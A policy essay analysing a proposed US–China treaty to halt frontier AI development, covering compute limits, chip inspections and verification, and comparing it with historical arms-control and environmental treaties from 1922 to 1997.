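China's chip industry is another reason to want it in the treaty. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the treaty could work even if some countries stayed out, because a coalition could cut them off from chips. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them on ASML's machines. Chips also wear out, so a country that could not buy new ones would fall behind even if it began with a stock. China is the country best able to do without the coalition's chips, because it is trying to build every step of the supply chain itself.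 If it joined, hardly anyone outside the treaty could make a modern AI chip.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of better AI, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets. The United States would also give up its lead, although not all at once. Companies could go on running existing models, so American companies would keep their best products but could no longer use their far greater computing power to build better models.

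MIRI's researchers also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is awkward for them because they doubt that anyone could control such a system. The narrow scope of the monitoring may be more reassuring, since it would cover data centres and perhaps tens of thousands of specialists.

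### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sets these limits on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, with inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit would have forbidden DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as R1. The lower limit is for existing models, and deals with the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so no treaty could recall them, but a treaty could stop anyone from improving them much. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro mainly through more post-training, so this limit could matter as much as the ban on new models.

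A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would then both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, so a Chinese official could block a run in California and an American could block one in Hangzhou. Exceptions could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

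Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The threshold in the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies is about 750 H100s. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and monitor how their owners used them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were being used for, the owner would have to turn them off.

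The draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban covers research on better AI chips and on distributed training methods that would escape inspection. Scientists could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to stop progress by limiting chips alone.

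### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by unanimous agreement. A technical body would run the treaty from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. The body's director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either country could prevent a lasting reduction.

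Other countries would join with much less say. To encourage them, MIRI would offer access to the coalition's computing power and give poorer members technical help. Countries that refused would face a ban on exports of AI chips and possibly a boycott of their AI services. MIRI would also have governments warn researchers that they risked arrest if they moved abroad to continue forbidden work.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would hold Taiwan to the treaty's limits without making it a party.

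Any party could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, and the draft does not exclude the suspected country from the vote, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no right to refuse. Even so, no state has ever requested one under the convention, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. In practice, each country would depend heavily on its own intelligence service, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it learned to both countries.

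As a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, a party to the treaty could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country. But if the United States or China cheated, the other would have to attack a nuclear power to carry out the threat, so it would more likely leave the treaty and resume development. Fear of that response would probably keep both countries in compliance, as it does in game-theory models where each side's restraint depends on the other's.

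### How it would start and end

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path to the treaty in stages, without recommending it over others. The two heads of state would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Officials would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year and warn each other of large training runs. After that, the governments would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, with binding limits coming at the fourth stage. Although the plan makes China a founding party, its first steps are not binding, and it sets no date for the rest.

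Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic treaty, which would also "need to include the US and China". It too has a compute threshold, but developers could exceed it if outside auditors were satisfied. Government AI safety institutes would test each large model at intervals during training, and governments would have to pause the work if an institute found an unacceptable risk. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management.

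This conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues would cost AI companies much less than the MIRI draft. But it would rely heavily on the tests, and Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Institutes could probably examine only their own country's models closely, so the United States and China would have to accept each other's test results. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

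The MIRI draft has no end date, while Finke, who assumes that China and the NATO countries would sign, recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke also considers simpler conditions for lifting the limits, such as a period without AI accidents. But a lack of accidents under a cap would be weak evidence that development without one is safe, and anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident deliberately.

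A state could leave Finke's treaty at four months' notice and keep its chips. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to disable or hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A great power seems unlikely to do this just as it decided that the treaty no longer served its interests. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

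Finke would include no right to withdraw if every country able to build frontier AI had signed. The right exists mainly because a country outside the treaty might catch up, so Chinese membership would remove the strongest reason for it.

### How inspectors would check

Chips are the easiest part of the treaty to check because a large data centre is hard to hide. It can use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. Smaller groups of chips are harder to find, but they also take longer to do anything forbidden:

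| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of these chips in one hidden building could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to trace chips sold years ago as well as watch new ones leave the factory.

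*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting for known data centres. The operator keeps a record of every job its chips do. Inspectors rerun some of these jobs on computers that both countries trust, to check that the record is accurate. The operator then shows that the chips had too little unexplained time for a forbidden run.

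This method requires a nearly complete record of chip use when the threshold is low. Under the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in 1.2 days, so the record would have to account for about 99.7% of their time over a year. With a limit of 10²⁶, the run would take 117 days, and a record covering just over two-thirds of the year would be enough. The MIRI limit is therefore safer if everyone obeys it, but much harder to check.

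Inspectors might avoid the problem by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and a slow one to everything else. Such a group could run an existing model but could hardly take part in a larger training run. The method would be less effective if developers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft forbids research on such training.

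In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely separate ways to check large AI projects. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. A cheat would have to defeat all six, and Baker and colleagues think any one of them could work alone if fully developed.

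None of the technical methods is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until engineers solve problems such as proving that a chip's physical design matches its published one. Governments could start using the human methods fairly soon, but their success would depend on how loyal the staff were and how well they lied. Scher and Thiergart also say that most technical methods need years of work, though they think more physical access to data centres could often make up for that. Scher co-wrote both this study and the MIRI draft, so the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues is the more independent check on whether the treaty would be workable. Its list of unsolved problems suggests that a treaty signed in 2026 would have to rely largely on inspectors, informers and intelligence services.

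### Cheaper training and a fixed threshold

Even perfect inspections would enforce only the treaty's compute limit, which would restrict AI abilities less as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. They set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the amount DeepSeek used for V3, a model they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. At their estimated rate, a developer could match V3 within the limit after one year of progress. The draft is now a year old, so this is probably already possible.

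The table extends the same rate to 2030:

| Year | Compute that 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth with 2025 methods | Limit needed to stay as strict as in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2028 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 2030 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

By 2030 the ban would have to start below 10²² FLOP, where the draft currently requires no monitoring. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could do a run of that size in three days. To make such a run take two years again, governments would have to register anything more powerful than a fifteenth of one H100. That would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

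The rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews several estimates. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own.

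Low thresholds may last longer than the average rate of progress suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested major innovations from an 11-year period in which efficiency is thought to have improved 22,000-fold. At small scales, those innovations could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, because several of the best ideas help mainly in large training runs. A 100-fold improvement over that period is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would not need to be cut to 10²² FLOP for 11 years, instead of a little over four. It is unclear whether a 10²⁴ FLOP run counts as small in this sense.

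Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong incentive to keep improving efficiency. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in chips. China has far more compute than such a country, so a treaty that left it out would come under strain much sooner.

The Council could keep lowering the threshold, but both countries would have to agree each time, and a government whose companies were good at training with little compute might refuse. The draft therefore also restricts research. This could make the treaty more balanced too, because each country would give up the kind of progress it finds easiest. A limit on compute alone would constrain the United States more, because it has many more chips, while Chinese companies could go on improving their models with better methods. A ban on new methods alone would constrain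 China more.

But research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half the innovations behind DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3 using fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number a laboratory could own without declaring them, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such group of chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including AI programs that review a company's code, rewards for whistleblowers and sting operations.

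Large experiments would still be visible, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher also expects most researchers to obey the law, and guesses that total effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If AI systems did most of the research by then, a secret project would need few people, so it would have few potential whistleblowers. Close monitoring would be easier to justify for AI systems than for people, but inspectors would first have to find the systems.

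### Warships and biological weapons

Critics doubt that governments could verify compliance with such a treaty. In May 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised the Trump administration in *AI Dialogue with China* to talk to Beijing but sign nothing. The naval powers of the 1920s could limit one another's battleships by weight, but the institute argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research.

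The MIRI draft limits chips and training compute, not parameters, and inspectors can count chips much as naval inspectors could measure ships. But unlike a ship's tonnage, a given amount of compute becomes roughly three times as effective each year. A treaty would therefore need constant revision to keep limiting capability.

R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme, and it later emerged that South Africa and Iraq had cheated too. The states that complied gave up their weapons without knowing that others had kept theirs. Finke adds that the convention now has 189 parties and that none has ever formally withdrawn. A state that can cheat in secret has little reason to leave. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted the Soviet violation, and in 2025 the United States was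 still accusing Russia and North Korea of breaking the treaty.

The convention has no system of inspections, so its failure is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against a treaty with inspectors in the data centres. The comparison is therefore weak for large training runs, but it is close for research. A few scientists with eight chips are about as easy to hide as a small biological laboratory, and their work could be just as hard to distinguish from legitimate science. If R Street is right, governments could reasonably agree to limit large training runs before they trusted each other on research, but such a treaty would become less effective as training became cheaper.

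### Evasion inside China

The Chinese government might also sign in good faith but struggle to control its own officials and companies. Local leaders in China advance partly by producing economic growth, and a successful AI company brings investment and prestige. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. Local governments might similarly tamper with an AI company's reports. Regulators would have trouble stopping them, because they cannot easily defy powerful officials or a company that national leaders favour.

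Companies have their own motives to cheat. A developer could train several models just below the threshold on smuggled chips, then merge them into a stronger one. American companies would be tempted too, but Chinese firms often have weaker internal oversight and less reason to fear lawsuits. As China learned to make its own advanced chips, its government would have less to lose by allowing such cheating.

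Under the MIRI draft, American inspectors would approve medium-sized runs on site at Chinese data centres, so local officials could not simply file a false report. But each country would police its own researchers through a national agency, and local protection could do the most harm there. Whistleblowers could help, and the draft would oblige other parties to offer them and their families asylum.

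China's central government can enforce rules that its leaders care about. Cheating on air pollution fell only after Beijing sent inspection teams that did not depend on the provinces. In the civil nuclear industry, China already accepts IAEA inspectors, who work alongside two national agencies. Neither agency is independent of the Communist Party, yet the arrangement works fairly well because the inspectors can check the facts for themselves. Nuclear plants are large and cannot move, so they are a much better precedent for data centres than for small research teams.

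## Earlier treaties that left out, delayed or required a major power

China lets international inspectors into its civil nuclear plants today, but for decades it condemned the main nuclear treaties and stayed out of them. Other treaties have also operated without a great power, or have lost one. Six of them, concluded between 1922 and 1997, give some idea of how China and the United States might respond to an AI agreement.

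### Japan's smaller navy

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In February 1922 they agreed to stop by signing the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits the total weight of each country's capital ships, its largest warships apart from aircraft carriers. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

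Japan's ceiling was 60% of the American one, although its naval staff had wanted 70%. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return. The United States had far more industry, so an open race would probably have left Japan with less than 60%. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so an American fleet sent to fight near Japan would have had no strong harbour there.

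The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice. In 1930 a treaty signed in London limited smaller warships too. Many Japanese officers hated it, and that November an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had supported it. Hamaguchi died the next year. Japan then demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain. It gave notice that it was ending the earlier treaty on 29 December 1934, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

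Japan had accepted a smaller navy for almost 13 years by then, and the United States began no new battleship until 1937. It's hard to say how much the unequal ratio contributed to Japan's departure. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, so its government might have abandoned a fairer treaty too.

A treaty that froze AI development at its current level would put China in Japan's position, but with a worse ratio. If the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, a ceiling proportional to present holdings would give China about 6% of the American total. The MIRI draft sets one limit per training run for everybody rather than national quotas, so it is closer to the 35,000-ton limit on each ship. American companies would still keep their better existing models, so Beijing would probably want something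 in return, as Tokyo did. The obvious candidate is access to chips, which Amodei wants to keep withholding.

The notice period also suited battleships better than it would suit AI. The *Yamato* took four years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond before a new ship was at sea. A country that trails by six or seven months in AI could overtake the leader well within two years. The parties to the Washington treaty planned to review its limits after eight years to account for technical change, but an AI training threshold would be long out of date by then.

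Two of the treaty's ideas would carry over more easily. One was that no party could build a warship above the limits for an outside country, or give or sell one of its own warships to a foreign navy. A similar rule for AI would stop parties from selling chips or renting data centres to outsiders for training runs that the parties had forbidden themselves.

In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new naval treaty without Japan. Article 4 (in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) lowered the largest permitted gun on a capital ship from 16 inches to 14, but only if the other parties to the Washington treaty agreed. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16. In 1938 the three governments used another clause to raise the limit on a battleship's weight to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could similarly set a strict limit that loosens automatically if China does not accept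 it by a certain date. The parties could then start without China and avoid a dispute about whether they could leave. But China could loosen the limit for all of them by refusing to accept it.

### A test ban without China

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out China, which had not yet built a nuclear weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, largely because of public alarm about radioactive fallout. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote President John F. Kennedy telling advisers in January 1963 that the main purpose of a test ban was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". Kennedy thought that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful" and hoped that Moscow would help to put pressure on Beijing.

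The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declined. In Moscow that July, he told the American envoy Averell Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". He also withdrew an earlier offer to allow two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Without inspections, underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the negotiators banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under the text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the ban would take effect once the three original parties ratified it, and any other state could join.

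China attacked the treaty at once. On 31 July, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, an end to all tests, including underground ones, and a world summit to arrange this. Chinese officials also asked Pakistan not to sign, as a record of the conversation at the University of Maryland shows. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted as many signatures as possible in order to isolate Beijing. If that was his aim, it did not stop China from exploding its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over a year after the treaty took effect. The Chinese government's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly.

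The United States had considered using force to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. Its military chiefs studied sabotage, blockades and air strikes, and officials discussed commando raids with Taiwan. The chiefs thought open force was unrealistic without Soviet support, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. By the autumn of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson faced an election and the Soviet Union was still not interested. This is an awkward precedent for the MIRI draft, which relies on attacking illegal projects as a last resort. The United States would not attack a much weaker China in 1964, and China now has several hundred nuclear warheads.

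The treaty survived China's first nuclear test, although American leaders had expected otherwise. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test ban, and Kennedy had told the British prime minister that the United States would then have to resume testing. The three original parties never returned to testing in the atmosphere, and they did not need to, because they could still test underground. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the United States carried out 45 of the world's 60 nuclear tests in 1964.

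The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted without China partly because it required little of its parties. It reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. A similar AI treaty might ban help with biological weapons, or the publication of models above some level of hacking ability, while leaving companies free to train better ones. It could probably survive a Chinese refusal because it too would require little, and American developers would stay ahead. It would do little about loss of control, because the dangerous systems would still exist inside the companies.

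The parties also could not keep out the harm that outsiders caused. China tested 23 weapons in the atmosphere, all of them after 1963. The last test was on 16 October 1980, and its fallout began to pass over the American west coast four days later, according to EBSCO's *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test*. An open-weight model released in China would reach the United States faster than the fallout did, and it would not decay.

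China has never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* shows, and it did not join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but recognises those that had tested one before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so China could join and keep its weapons. CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from Chinese state television, says that China saw the treaty as a superpower conspiracy in the 1970s and changed its mind in the 1980s. In 1991 France announced that it would sign, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Premier Li Peng promised that August to join "in principle", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global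 Nuclear Treaty*.

China joined only when the treaty would no longer constrain it, 27 years after its first test. This fits the game-theory model in which a follower has its own reason to stop once it has caught up. That is less encouraging for anyone who wants China to stop while it is behind. But in 1963 China was poor, isolated and on bad terms with both superpowers, and it had nothing to lose from staying out. Today it trades with nearly every likely party to an AI agreement, so they could put far more pressure on it.

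### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests, including those underground. Its drafters wanted every important state to join, so Article XIV lists 44 states with nuclear technology, including China and the United States. The treaty takes effect only 180 days after all of them have ratified it. Several nuclear powers, including China, had insisted that the ban bind India. India left the talks in 1996 without signing, but it is still on the list.

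Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the United States. The treaty has 179 parties, but any one of the nine could by itself keep it out of force.

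A treaty that needs ratification by a long list of states can easily fail to take effect, even if most of them are willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10%. With two required states, it would be about 90%. Real decisions are linked, as Russia's was to America's, but this is still a good reason to require as few states as possible. An AI treaty that required only the United States and China would give two states a veto instead of 44, though they are the two governments least used to giving way.

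Most countries have behaved as if the ban were in force. The Arms Control Association counts ten nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. None of the three has signed. This doesn't prove that signing prevented tests, since a government that planned to test had good reason not to sign. Russia and the United States had also stopped testing several years earlier. But China tested until July 1996, two months before it signed, and the count includes no Chinese test since.

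France and China carried out all 12 of the world's nuclear tests from 1994 to 1996, while the test ban was being negotiated. Both countries had fallen behind in testing and wanted to finish their programmes before the ban. Chinese AI developers might similarly rush to start their largest possible training run once a limit looked likely, while it was still legal. American developers would have the same reason to hurry, and far more chips. Negotiators could reduce the problem by applying the limit to any run completed after the day the talks were announced, though governments would have trouble enforcing such a rule on companies that had not yet agreed to it.

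The missing ratifications also prevent inspections. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China denied it. Hansler and Atwood (2026) report in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* that the treaty organisation's sensors had detected nothing consistent with a test. Those sensors can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty has procedures for settling such disputes, but nobody can use them until it takes effect, so there was no agreed way to find out who was right.

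Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation overseeing the nuclear test ban treaty, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify it together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That would remove each government's fear of committing itself first. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 even though China had signed it, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, when 67 in favour were needed. China's signature did not persuade the senators who doubted that inspectors could detect cheating.

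### Missiles that the parties could not build

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted 31 years without China. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it took effect the following June. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missile, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch.

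China was not a party to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries at the United Nations to accept the same ban, but China had no interest in giving up weapons its defence depended on. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

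The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019 after six months' notice. Its formal reason was a Russian cruise missile that it and its European allies said broke the treaty. President Trump and his national security adviser, John Bolton, also complained that China was free to build missiles the treaty banned the United States from having. It's impossible to know whether either reason alone would have been enough, but later US actions suggest that China mattered. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for missiles of the banned range to the Philippines, which are much closer to China than to Russia.

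Worries about outsiders have weakened other two-country treaties too. Finke notes that President George W. Bush justified leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 by the need to defend the country against terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which had signed it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Trump administration wants a replacement that includes China. China has refused for years, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, as Japanese officers argued against the Washington ratio.

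The INF Treaty lasted so long because both parties had good substitutes for the missiles it banned. The United States could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and it did. A treaty that limited all frontier training would leave no such substitute, so progress by a country outside it would affect the parties much sooner. China, which was outside the INF Treaty, also needed decades to build its missile force, while its AI developers need months to match an American model. The INF case suggests that a treaty can last even if a country refuses to join, until that country becomes a serious rival in what the treaty bans. With AI, that would probably take a year or two.

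### Paying China to join

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the six. Its parties agreed in September 1987 to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. China was then a small user but was expected to make refrigerators for a billion people. Using CFCs in them could have cancelled out much of the parties' cuts.

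The Montreal Protocol could take effect without China. It needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. No single country could block it, but the main polluters as a group had to join. It came into force on 1 January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, which threatened countries that hoped to sell refrigerators abroad. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it met the same targets. The protocol is therefore a precedent for holding a state to a treaty's limits without its signature.

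The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join without money for new equipment. In June 1990, the parties created a fund in London of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in 1992. China ended nearly all its CFC production in 2007, two and a half years before its deadline.

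Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising again. In 2019 they traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, where officials had helped factories hide ordinary air pollution. Emissions fell again after China cracked down. Sensors in South Korea and Japan had detected the violation from outside China, but nobody could detect a small AI training run that way.

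The Montreal Protocol's three tools would work quite differently for AI. Its trade limits ended for a country when it joined, while Washington has not offered to lift its chip controls in return for anything. Beijing has refused the H200 chip, so such an offer might also be worth less to China than access to the refrigerator market was.

Money would matter much less in an AI agreement than it did in the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's fund, including the extra share for China and India, was $240 million over three years. Alibaba plans to spend more than 200 times as much on cloud computing and AI over the same length of time. CFCs also had substitutes that cost only a little more, so the fund could pay for China to make the same refrigerators without CFCs. Frontier AI has no similar substitute, and a government that sees AI as a source of national power is unlikely to give up its position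 for money. Shared benefits, such as the access to computing power that MIRI proposes for smaller countries, would probably be a better offer.

A ten-year grace period would be far too long when Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind American ones. It would make more sense to base the grace period on capability. American developers would stop first, and Chinese developers could continue until their models matched the American ones, which would take about six and a half months at full speed. China would then have no unequal ratio to resent. The United States would have to give up its lead, and open-weight models would spread dangerous abilities unless the same agreement limited their publication. But the most advanced models would not improve while China caught up, so the arrangement would add little risk of losing control of AI.

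The Montreal Protocol also began modestly and became stricter. The Vienna Convention of 1985 had only committed governments to research and cooperation. The first version of the protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Finke doubts there is time to do the same with AI, because ozone loss was slow and roughly steady, while AI improves exponentially. Finke's five-year treaty therefore puts the restrictions first.

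### Kyoto and the US Senate

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, with a 7% cut for the United States. It set no targets for China or other developing countries, on the principle that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should act first.

In July 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed any climate treaty that set limits for industrial countries without also setting them for developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

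The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without the United States because its threshold gave no country a veto at the start. It needed 55 ratifications, including ratifications by industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36%, so the other industrial countries could meet the threshold with their 64%. But Russia accounted for 17%, so once the United States had left, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol came into force in February 2005.

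Drafters of an AI treaty could decide whether to require China's participation by choosing what a weighted threshold counts, without naming any country. If the treaty needed states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, it would depend on the United States and could start without China. If it counted the countries whose developers were within a year of the frontier, China would almost certainly be necessary.

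By 2006 China had become the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and by 2012 its emissions were nearly triple their 1997 level. Critics could say that the US Senate had been right. The Kyoto Protocol also gave China a reason to remain without a target. European and Japanese buyers could meet part of their obligations by paying for emission cuts in developing countries, and China earned more than half of the credits for these cuts while it had no target of its own. The Montreal fund, by contrast, paid China to accept limits.

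Byrd–Hagel looks like strong support for the claim that Washington will not bind itself unless China does the same. But senators have approved several treaties that left China out:

| Senate vote | China's position at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Refused to sign | Approved, 80–19 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Had not joined | Approved, 83–0 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Not a party | Approved, 93–5 |
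| Byrd–Hagel resolution, 1997 | Exempt from proposed limits | Opposed such a treaty, 95–0 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Had signed | Rejected, 48–51 |

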